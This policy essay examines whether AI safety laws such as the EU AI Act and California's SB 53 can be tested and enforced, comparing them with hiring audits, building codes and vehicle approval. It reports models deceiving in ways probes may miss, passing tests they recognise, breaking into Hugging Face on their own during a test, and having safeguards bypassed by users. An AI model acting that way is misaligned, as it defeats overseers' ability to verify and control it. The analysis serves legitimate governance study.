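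These results are impressive, but a 1 per cent false alarm rate is a problem when deception is rare. Suppose one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, the probe would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 honest ones, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real. The researchers also needed examples of deception to build and check the probes. A model with an objective that nobody has thought of might deceive in a way that looks different internally from those examples.

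A blind exercise provides some evidence on hidden objectives too. One group of researchers trained a model to have one, and other teams tried to find it. Teams with access to the data and to interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, did much better than a team with neither. This shows that access helps, but it is hard to tell how much of the advantage came from the tools and how much from the data. Sparse autoencoders, more elaborate tools designed to separate a model's activity into individual concepts, have done worse than simple probes on several practical tasks.

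Some of Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. But in December 2026 the company's interpretability team wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. An authority should be at least as cautious before it accepts the tools' results as proof of compliance. Monitoring a model in use can provide evidence that tests before release cannot, although frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

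### Which duties can a company demonstrate today?

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways of checking them. It distinguishes controls, such as confirming that a procedure or feature exists, from tests of how the system behaves. Five of the seven checks for robustness and safety are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks, while all seven checks for human oversight are controls. For example, an inspector would confirm that an operator can take over from the system and that it keeps logs nobody can secretly alter.

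Providers can test how well human oversight works, as well as putting controls in place. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice them. A provider could plant 300 wrong recommendations among an operator's normal cases. If the operator caught them all, the provider could claim a miss rate below about 1 per cent under those conditions. This would be much better evidence of alertness than a training certificate.

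Paul and Nandy go furthest in turning the Act into tests, with 43 automated checks. Since the Act gives no pass marks, they have each provider declare its own, based on its documented performance and a minimum drawn from the state of the art. In two case studies, the checks found everything a manual expert audit had found, with about 75 per cent less work. Others can challenge a declared number more easily than a vague assurance. But the manual auditors had no agreed pass marks either, so matching their findings doesn't show that the declared pass marks were right.

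The table applies the evidence on testing to the main duties under the AI Act and SB 53. "Yes" means that a competent inspector could use today's methods to check compliance.

| Duty | Demonstrable now? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act** | | |
| Run a risk management process (Article 9) | Yes | Records show whether the provider took the required steps |
| Leave only acceptable risk (Article 9) | In part | Tests can measure common failures but not very rare ones, and there is no agreed level |
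| Keep logs (Article 12) | Yes | An inspector can read them |
| Let people override and stop the system (Article 14) | Yes | An inspector can try it |
| Enable overseers to stay alert and interpret output correctly (Article 14) | In part | Planted errors can measure alertness, but no general test shows that an explanation matches how the model reached its answer |
| Achieve appropriate accuracy (Article 15) | In part | Tests can measure it on representative cases, but most uses have no pass mark |
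| Be as resilient as possible (Article 15) | In part | Tests cover the faults and attacks that testers think of |
| Reliably prevent forbidden intimate images | In part | Tests can bound the failure rate for a given set of attempts, but not for every attacker |
| Assess dangerous abilities (Article 55) | In part | A success proves that an ability exists, but a failure doesn't prove that it is absent |
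| Rule out hidden objectives, where a risk assessment under Article 55 depends on it | No | A model that recognises tests can pass them all, and internal evidence is not yet reliable enough |
| **SB 53** | | |
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Anyone can read it |
| Follow the framework | In part | Records can prove that a company kept a specific promise, but not a vague one |
| Assess catastrophic risk | In part | Records show that the company made the assessment, but no test can confirm that a catastrophe is very unlikely |
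| Report serious incidents | In part | Records can expose a late report, but can't show that the company noticed every incident |

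## What happens when a duty has no agreed test

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so nobody knows yet how authorities will enforce them without agreed tests. Older laws with a similar gap offer some evidence on whether such duties lead to checkbox compliance or go unenforced. The closest match is a New York City law on hiring software, in force since July 2023.

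### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 covers employers who use automated tools to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. Every year an independent auditor must compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

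For a tool that selects candidates, auditors calculate each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. But the law has no pass mark, so an employer whose tool scores 0.2 complies as long as it publishes the figure. The city's rules also leave much of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it.

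For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

About 95 per cent of employers had no published audit, but nobody can tell how many of them were breaking the law. The law applies only if the tool replaces human judgment or substantially assists it. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition, and two companies with identical software can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply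 to them. An employer without a published audit may be breaking the law, may have no such tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". A law with such a loose scope is hard to enforce even where the test itself is clear.

### What the audits contained

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8, a common warning level in American discrimination law. Fair tools could explain this, but so could selective publication. Auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding the audit may have been the safer legal choice, because one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help rejected applicants win a much larger discrimination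 case.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. More than half of these contained at least one ratio below 0.8, so some employers did publish unflattering results. (Each audit contains many ratios, which is partly why this figure looks so different from nine in 386.)

The quality was often poor. At least one audit used invented applicants whose scores came from a random number generator, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats real people. In 83 per cent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and this can matter a good deal. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so that the women's ratio is 0.9, and another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be

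$$\frac{45}{100+20} = 0.375$$

and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 20 were women and the tool selected them, it would rise to 1.08. Gerchick and colleagues repeated this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They acknowledge that the worst case is unlikely. When they divided the missing applicants among the groups in proportion to the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent.

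An audit of random numbers is almost purely checkbox compliance, but companies can still advertise the result. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

### Who checked the auditors

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems. They also found that 75 per cent of their test calls to the city's hotline never reached the right department.

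Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that carries out these bias audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but it refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without waiting for a complaint.

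The missing pass mark explains only part of this failure. The 17 potential problems concerned matters such as the auditors' independence, the data they used and whether employers had posted the results properly. An inspector can check the posting by opening a web page. The city was failing to enforce duties that needed no new method to check, so it would probably have failed to enforce a pass mark too.

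### Leaking houses in New Zealand

New Zealand's building code is an example of an outcome-based rule without a reliable test. Until the early 1990s, the country prescribed how to build. A new code took effect in January 1993 and instead set required results, such as that exterior walls keep out water that would cause damage. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* explains that the government wanted more innovation and efficiency. Builders could use an "alternative solution" if tests, expert advice or comparisons with approved documents persuaded a council or private certifier that it would meet the code.

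They used this freedom to build Mediterranean-style houses in a much wetter climate. The houses had no eaves, and a continuous layer of plaster or similar cladding often sat directly against the timber frame, with no gap for water to drain. From 1995 the timber was often untreated. Wind drove rain into cracks, the water couldn't get out, and the frames rotted. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, stress that builders adopted these features gradually and for separate reasons, without evidence of how they would perform together.

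The accounting firm PwC estimated in 2009 that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes were affected. Its central estimate was 42,000 homes at a total cost of NZ$11.3 billion, or about NZ$270,000 per home. Easton's *Regulatory Lessons from the Leaky Home Experience* cites estimates of up to NZ$33 billion.

A columnist in the trade magazine Building Today defends the code on the grounds that no leaky building ever complied with it. That is true by definition, because the code prohibits walls that let in damaging water, but it is little help to a council official who has to approve the drawings before the house is built. A leak is easy to recognise, unlike robustness in AI, but officials lacked a good way to predict whether an unfamiliar wall would leak in five or ten years.

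The national regulator that checked the officials did no better. According to *The BIA and leaky buildings*, a city council complained that the regulator had approved the council's inspection process in 1995, then sharply criticised the same practices in 2003, after the crisis had emerged. May (2007), in *Regulatory regimes and accountability*, finds gaps in accountability under similar rules for fire, food and nuclear safety.

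In 2004 the government moved back towards prescriptive rules. The experiment was less clearly a mistake overall than the repair bill suggests. Layton put the net cost at about NZ$1.4 billion, after adjusting for inflation, the timing of repairs and what would have happened under the old rules. By that calculation, freer rules would have offset this cost if they had raised the industry's productivity by 1.8 per cent a year, but nobody has shown that they did. Any such gain would also have been spread thinly over everyone who bought a building, while some families were left with a house they couldn't live in.

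### The Dutch benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims for possible fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately those with parents from immigrant backgrounds. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* attributes the failure to the lack of a published standard for acceptable error rates or adequate human review. With such a standard, an outsider could have noticed the errors and forced a correction before the harm built up.

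The algorithm was only part of the problem. Officials demanded that families repay entire benefits over small paperwork mistakes, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this practice until 2019. A limit on false alarms might have stopped the authority from flagging so many innocent people, but it would not have changed how officials treated the families they did flag.

### How discrimination law got its number

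American discrimination law is the best example of a duty that is useful without an agreed test. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics, but the Act sets no statistical measure of discrimination. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled in *Griggs v. Duke Power* that an employer could break the law unintentionally by using an employment test that excluded Black applicants at a much higher rate and had no proven connection to the job. The Court didn't specify how large the difference had to be.

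Federal agencies supplied a figure in guidelines issued in 1978. Under the "four-fifths rule", they generally treat it as evidence of "adverse impact" if a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Suppose an employer hires 50 per cent of the men who apply and 30 per cent of the women:

$$\frac{0.30}{0.50} = 0.6$$

The ratio is below 0.8, so the agencies would want an explanation. The employer can still defend its test with a study showing that the scores predict job performance. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and courts don't treat it as the definition of discrimination.

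Employers therefore spent 14 years under a duty with no agreed test, yet the duty was enforceable and amounted to more than paperwork. But hiring is a favourable case. Rejected applicants know they were rejected and have a reason to sue. Employers make enough hiring decisions for a court to compare groups, and their records show who applied and who got the job. By the time the agencies chose a figure, they had years of disputes to draw on. Nothing comparable exists for hidden objectives or catastrophic risk, where regulators hope there will never be a long series of cases to learn from.

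### Why the four-fifths rule fits AI hiring tools poorly

Just Security points out that the agencies wrote the 1978 guidelines for paper-and-pencil aptitude tests. These tests usually have a fixed pass mark. Hiring software often ranks applicants instead, and each employer chooses how far down the list to go.

Local Law 144 handles scoring tools by comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above it. The impact ratio is 1, which looks like perfect parity. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 and 70 of them are men, the actual selection rates are 7 per cent for men and 3 per cent for women, and the ratio is 0.43.

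The four-fifths rule also ignores sample size. If ten men and ten women apply and the employer hires five men and three women, the ratio of 0.6 fails, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8, which passes. A widely used tool might screen 10,000 men and 10,000 women and select 50 per cent of the men and 45 per cent of the women. The ratio of 0.9 passes easily, yet the gap is far too large to be chance, and 500 more women would have got an interview if the tool had selected them at the men's rate.

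The study that justifies a test is also harder to produce for a machine learning model. An employer could use the same paper test for years and compare people's scores with their later job performance. If a vendor updates its model every few months, the study may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Neither Congress nor the EEOC has written a machine learning equivalent of the 1978 guidelines, and Just Security argues that companies are filling the gap with their own documents.

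A published measure also needs an authority willing to use it. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results without proof of intent, the kind the four-fifths rule is for. Applicants can still bring such cases themselves.

### Enforcement of AI duties up to December 2026

California's SB 53 had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. KQED reports that the break-in involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials concluded the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

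That threshold is very clear, but it excluded one of the first publicly known cases of frontier models attacking another company on their own. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, considers the narrower law a mistake. The episode shows the risk of limiting the law to what inspectors can easily verify, because legislators have to guess in advance which incidents will matter.

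Authorities fell back on broader powers. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI in August over what the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) calls a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". California opened a formal investigation, and the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report, notes that OpenAI signed a binding agreement with the state when it restructured in 2025. The agreement included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety. California can compare OpenAI's conduct with that agreement whether or not SB 53 covers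 the incident.

The Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. None of these investigations had produced a public finding by early December, and California appears to have imposed no penalty under SB 53. The European AI Office has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, but doesn't appear to have done so. Four months is a short time for such a case, so the lack of fines is only weak evidence that Article 55 can't be enforced.

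Colorado enacted an open duty before California did. Its 2024 AI law required companies to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, and courts were to presume that a company had done so if it completed the assessments and notices the law listed. In effect, a company could meet an outcome-based duty by following a process. The legislature postponed the law in August 2025, before it had applied to anyone. The delay is therefore evidence of how unpopular such a duty can be, but it provides little evidence of how the duty would work.

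The EU has more experience with the Digital Services Act, which has required very large online platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" since 2023. The platforms must also submit to an independent audit every year (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, *SoK*, 2026). The detailed rules for those audits distinguish three risks, according to *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024). Inherent risk is the chance that a platform of that type breaks the rules, control risk is the chance that its own checks miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. These distinctions help an auditor decide where to look, but they don't settle how much a platform must reduce the spread of, say, election disinformation.

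In December 2025 the European Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against the social network X, for misleading verification badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. An official can check each of these by using the site or requesting the data. To impose the fine, the Commission did not need to answer the harder question of whether X had reduced systemic risks sufficiently.

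### Can courts supply the missing standard?

Defenders of vague duties can point out that courts have applied words like "reasonable" for centuries. A company that doesn't know how much care a judge will demand has a reason to take more. A court can also order a company to hand over evidence that the company would never publish, and it doesn't have to accept the industry's usual practice as good enough. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

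Hiring cases give this argument some support. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a 2023 settlement between the EEOC and a tutoring company accused of using software to reject women over 55 and men over 60. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying what AI agents claim, cites the case as establishing that existing discrimination law covers AI hiring tools, but a settlement sets no precedent. The case was also unusually easy, because nobody needs a statistical test to see that software rejects everyone over a certain age.

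In *Mobley v. Workday*, the applicants have the harder task of showing that a complicated screening product puts them at a disadvantage. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday, the software company, could itself face such a claim, and in 2025 provisionally allowed applicants over 40 across the country to join it. The case is already a wider inquiry than New York City has carried out under Local Law 144. Illinois courts may hear similar cases, because the state has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026 (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

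New Zealand's experience is much less encouraging. By the time the houses rotted, many of the builders' companies no longer existed. Any liable party that could pay had to cover the shares of those that couldn't, so councils, which were also liable, bore much of the cost. Under a later scheme, the government and the council each paid a quarter of the repair costs, and owners who accepted could no longer sue either of them. The national regulator had little or no liability. The people who had chosen the risky designs often paid nothing, and it is hard to see how the threat of a lawsuit could have made them careful.

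A large AI developer is less likely to disappear, but it can't pay more in damages than it owns. Courts can also make a bad rule worse, as the Dutch families found. Where no outside standard exists, Just Security expects judges to rely on what providers wrote about their own systems, so the first companies to reach court could end up defining what the law requires.

Disclosure may help with that last problem. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to collect evidence, which the state can check, before legislators commit to stricter rules. Singer and colleagues concede that California still has to strengthen its evaluators and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents, and the Hugging Face case supports this.

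Disclosure and liability each make sense alone, but Local Law 144 shows that together they reward an employer for hiding a bad audit, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcement agency, which would publish them all in one place. The city could also require employers who consider their tools exempt to file a short statement explaining why. It would then know how many such employers there are, and inspectors could ask some of them to show how the software works.

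## Would the vehicle model work for general-purpose AI?

Much of the vehicle model's appeal is that a carmaker in Europe can't sell cars without a certificate. By contrast, an employer in New York can decide for itself that the hiring law doesn't cover it. The table compares the vehicle model with the two main regimes for AI.

| | AI Act, high-risk systems | Frontier safety frameworks | Vehicle type-approval |
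|---|---|---|---|
| **Required property** | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and effective human oversight | Severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, stay at an acceptable level | Compliance with technical rules, such as those on braking; for driverless vehicles, no unreasonable risk |
| **Who sets the acceptable level** | The provider, under the draft standard on risk management | The developer | Governments; for driverless vehicles, the manufacturer sets criteria and must satisfy the authority |
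| **Test method** | None agreed for most uses | The developer's own tests | Published tests; for driverless vehicles, also simulation, audits and a safety argument |
| **Who checks, and with what access** | Usually the provider; authorities can demand documents and logs | The developer; some outside evaluators see internal models and data | The authority and its technical service, with a vehicle, the documents and the factory |
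| **When** | Before sale, from December 2027 | Before release, and increasingly during training | Before sale, then on the road |
| **After an update** | New assessment only after a "substantial modification" | The developer decides what to test again | The manufacturer reports every change, and the authority decides whether to test again |
| **Sanction** | Fines | Up to $1 million per violation under SB 53; none for a purely voluntary promise | Withdrawal of approval, recalls, and fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle |

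Most of the entries in the last column are not specific to vehicles. A government could also require AI developers to report changes, admit inspectors and withdraw a model on request, but the test method would be much harder to copy.

### Which AI products resemble a car?

Vehicle regulators have several advantages. An automated car operates only on the roads and at the speeds its manufacturer has specified. Its brakes fail in ways that physics describes. Regulators can compare it with a human driver, and they can count crashes over millions of miles to check whether approved cars are safe in practice.

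The vehicle model partly fits a hiring tool. The tool reads applications for particular jobs, so a tester can collect a fair sample. But no physical law connects its score for one CV with its score for another, and recruiters are a doubtful benchmark, since a tool that matches their decisions also matches their prejudices. Employers have plenty of records, but these lack the most useful outcome, which is how rejected applicants would have done the job. This makes it hard to set a limit on wrongful rejections.

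Software that looks for tumours in scans is much closer to a car. It handles one type of scan for a known group of patients. Its readings can be compared with doctors' readings of the same scans, and a biopsy or later diagnosis usually shows who was right. Biology explains the disease, but not why the software makes mistakes. The test also has to cover the people who work with the software because, as Bisconti and Galisai point out, the risk from a predictive tool depends on how staff interpret its output and how false alarms affect their trust in it.

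A general-purpose model has almost none of these advantages. The same model may write software, give legal advice and comfort someone in distress. Testers can compare it with people on a single task, such as an exam, but no careful and competent human does everything it does. Nobody counts harmful conversations the way police count crashes, and it isn't clear whether to calculate the rate of harm per conversation, per user or per completed task.

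### Crash tests and drug trials

Stanovsky and colleagues think the comparison with other products fails at a deeper level. They examine two successes of regulation, crash tests and drug approval, and argue that both depend on a causal theory that connects the test with cases nobody has tested. For crash tests, the theory is Newton's laws. For drugs, their simplified example is dosing by weight:

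$$\text{dose} = \text{patient's weight} \times \text{dose per kilogram}$$

Pharmacologists have reason to think that weight affects how the body absorbs a drug. A trial therefore includes patients of different weights, and its results for 60-kilogram patients apply to future patients of about that weight. Stanovsky and colleagues require only that the theory be the best science offers, even if it is incomplete.

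Stanovsky and colleagues argue that a neural network instead picks up whatever patterns in its training data improve its performance, including accidental ones. Some models learned to answer "yes" to every question containing the words "Do you see a", and others labelled every sports picture as tennis. Publishing the training data and the network's design would not solve this. When a car or a drug causes unexpected harm, researchers can correct the theory and regulators can change the test, but Stanovsky and colleagues see no theory of deep learning to correct.

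The argument is convincing for crash tests but less so for drugs. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without fully knowing why it works. The evidence for it comes from randomized trials, which can show that a drug works without a theory of its mechanism.

Thalidomide, Stanovsky and colleagues' own cautionary example, also supports approval more than they suggest. The drug, sold for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. It never went on general sale in the United States because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), found the manufacturer's safety evidence inadequate and withheld approval. She did so before anyone had established that the drug harmed unborn children. An authority that can refuse a product for lack of evidence can prevent harm that it doesn't yet understand.

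But a drug remains the same molecule for as long as it is on sale, and patients don't try to make it fail. Developers also revise a model repeatedly until it passes a benchmark, which Stanovsky and colleagues consider a serious flaw in AI tests. Suppose a model that deserves to fail has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If a developer submits 20 versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

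$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Keeping the questions secret does not fully prevent this. An authority could write new questions for each attempt, much as vehicle authorities choose the exact combinations of speed and target in tests of a driverless shuttle. It could also count the attempts.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose that regulators sort AI by use. Where a malfunction would be too serious, as in medical devices or border control, a person would have to oversee the system's decisions and take responsibility for them, however well the system had scored. Games and spam filters would need only a warning label like those on cigarettes. Such labels cost little and don't mislead users. The stricter rule depends on human oversight, which is also hard to prove, and Stanovsky and colleagues worry that overseers could become a "rubber stamp". Applying the rule to driving would also take robotaxis,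 including Waymo's, off the road.

### Driverless cars have the same problem

Driverless cars, like general-purpose AI, rely on neural networks. Engineers can use Newton's laws to calculate the stopping distance once the brakes are on, but not to predict whether the software will recognise a cyclist carrying a ladder. Vehicle regulators therefore combined several kinds of evidence and then monitored the vehicles in service.

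The Global Technical Regulation that UNECE's forum adopted in June 2026 relies heavily on safety cases. The law firm Sidley's analysis of the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), found no quantitative performance requirements. Under the draft, for example, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and the manufacturer has to argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. American vehicle standards must by law be specific and objective, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text. So even governments with decades of experience regulating vehicles disagree about how far a safety case can replace a numerical test.

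This is a good answer to the claim that approval always needs a simple causal theory. But the different kinds of evidence support each other because they all concern the same limited domain. The manufacturer must describe where the vehicle will operate, including the roads, speed limits, weather, lighting and other traffic. A simulated drive and a real drive on a wet motorway are then both evidence that the vehicle is safe on wet motorways.

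Defining the domain takes work even for cars. At a UN meeting in May 2026, experts discussed a proposal to count animals as road users, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. A chatbot's developer would have to write a similar description of everything people might type.

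The new method also has little track record yet. According to the official notice (United Nations, 2026), UN Regulation No. 185, the version for countries with type-approval, will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the member countries object within six months of 30 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the experts' remaining work includes system updates, thresholds and the requirements for safety cases.

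### Proposals to approve AI models before release

In 2026, several prominent people called for AI to be approved before release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced AI to be "proven safe", as the FDA requires of drugs (Castro, 2026, *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*). In October, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called for an FDA-style system (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). On 4 December, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a draft bill, the *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which would require independent safety tests before use or deployment and ban the most dangerous systems.

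Researchers had already proposed procedures. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal modelled on aircraft certification, would have a regulator approve the largest projects twice, before training and before deployment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests phasing in requirements. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a case that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually need permission for it, as companies do for a rocket launch.

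The most influential supporter is probably Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that detailed rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. By June 2026, models had become good enough at finding security flaws that Amodei wanted binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test large models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release.

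Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Anthropic's detailed proposal (2026) would exempt small companies. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research.

Despite the comparison with aircraft, Anthropic's proposal contains no certificate that a developer must have before release. Under the approach it describes, an agency could act if it found one of four faults:

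- the developer had not completed or published the required documents and evaluation;
- the evaluator was not independent or qualified;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe.

An inspector could establish most of the first three today. The fourth depends on what "significant" means, and under one suggested safeguard the agency could not substitute its own view of the risk. The result would be closer to a compulsory audit than to type-approval. That may be wise, since Anthropic concedes that there is no mature system of independent evaluation yet.

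OpenAI's rival plan has the same gap. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises it for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors the system would need.

### The case against approval

Castro, of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objects that AI models are closer to speech or publishing than to drugs, and that Americans don't need the government's permission to publish. The comparison is weak for a model that can break into computer systems. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), which considers licensing modelled on aviation, drugs and nuclear power, concludes that rules requiring approval would generally be constitutional.

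Castro's point about speed is stronger. Safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years, while AI developers release new models every few months. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser quoted in Willison (2026), says developers have only a few months to recover their costs before competitors catch up. But a short review may not find much, since METR needed eleven weeks to assess a single threshold at Anthropic.

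Castro also warned in May that officials could use model approval for political ends. In June, President Trump signed an order that set up government vetting of the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, according to Newsday (2026). Days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the government discovered that users could bypass the model's safeguards and ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals (Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026)). OpenAI then temporarily limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

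Ball argues in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that this amounted to compulsory licensing, and that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", not even the administration. The episode supports Castro's warning, but it is a poor guide to type-approval, because the risk of favouritism comes largely from letting officials grant approval without a published test. Under type-approval, an official with a grudge against a carmaker still can't fail its car on braking if the car stops within 70 metres.

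Castro's last objection is harder to answer. A government can keep unapproved foreign cars out of its showrooms, but it can't easily stop people from downloading a model published abroad.

Other critics doubt that an AI model is the right thing to approve. Carpenter (2024), who explores how FDA-style approval might apply to AI, lists the difficulty of defining the product among the main problems, along with deep uncertainty about the harms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses California's SB 1047 as an example. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below that line, yet it could outperform many larger models at coding and mathematics. Such models also do better when they use more computation to answer, so their ability depends partly on how people run them.

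Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company, for instance once its spending on AI research passes a certain amount. This would also cover dangers that arise before release, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. The vehicle model already includes some regulation of the company, because European authorities certify a driverless vehicle manufacturer's safety management as well as the vehicle.

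### What could transfer now

Incident reporting needs a good definition of what to report, but no pass mark. The AI Act already requires reporting for the most powerful general-purpose models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty depends on one unclear definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a repository of shared software, and has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian health portal in June. In November the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

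A prescribed list of incidents, like the one for driverless vehicles, would leave companies less room for interpretation, provided it included near misses. Anthropic's proposal would count a loss of control only if it caused death or bodily injury, the same condition that kept the Hugging Face break-in outside California's law. But the proposal would add a separate category for some models that deceive their developers.

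The vehicle model's approach to approving updates could partly work for general-purpose AI. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that developers change their models almost weekly. If an authority took 30 days to review each change, it would have about four waiting at any time. Bisconti and Galisai suggest deciding in advance which changes require a new assessment. For example, a developer might report a small correction, rerun standard tests after further training, and submit a new safety case before letting the model act through other software.

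Authorities could also start auditing safety cases. An auditor can check whether the tests cited in a safety case took place, whether someone independent tried to refute its argument, and whether the developer left out unwelcome results. The auditor would still have to judge whether the argument was strong enough, as vehicle authorities now do with driverless cars.

Withdrawal is technically easier for some AI models than for cars, because the developer can cut off access without customers having to return anything. *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut access to Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos 5, after the June order. This works only while the developer runs the model on servers it controls, because it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

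Numerical pass marks, comparisons with a careful human and limits such as one death in ten million hours only work for a bounded use. Anthropic's four risk areas make the review more manageable by limiting the types of harm it covers, but an attacker can still try to cause each harm through any of the model's uses. A developer could instead seek approval for one product built on the model, such as a tool that sorts chest X-rays by urgency. The authority could set a minimum sensitivity for the tool and compare it with radiologists. Carmakers similarly sought approval for lane keeping on motorways before driverless travel in cities, and the motorway approval did not cover city streets.

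## Who should decide how much risk is acceptable?

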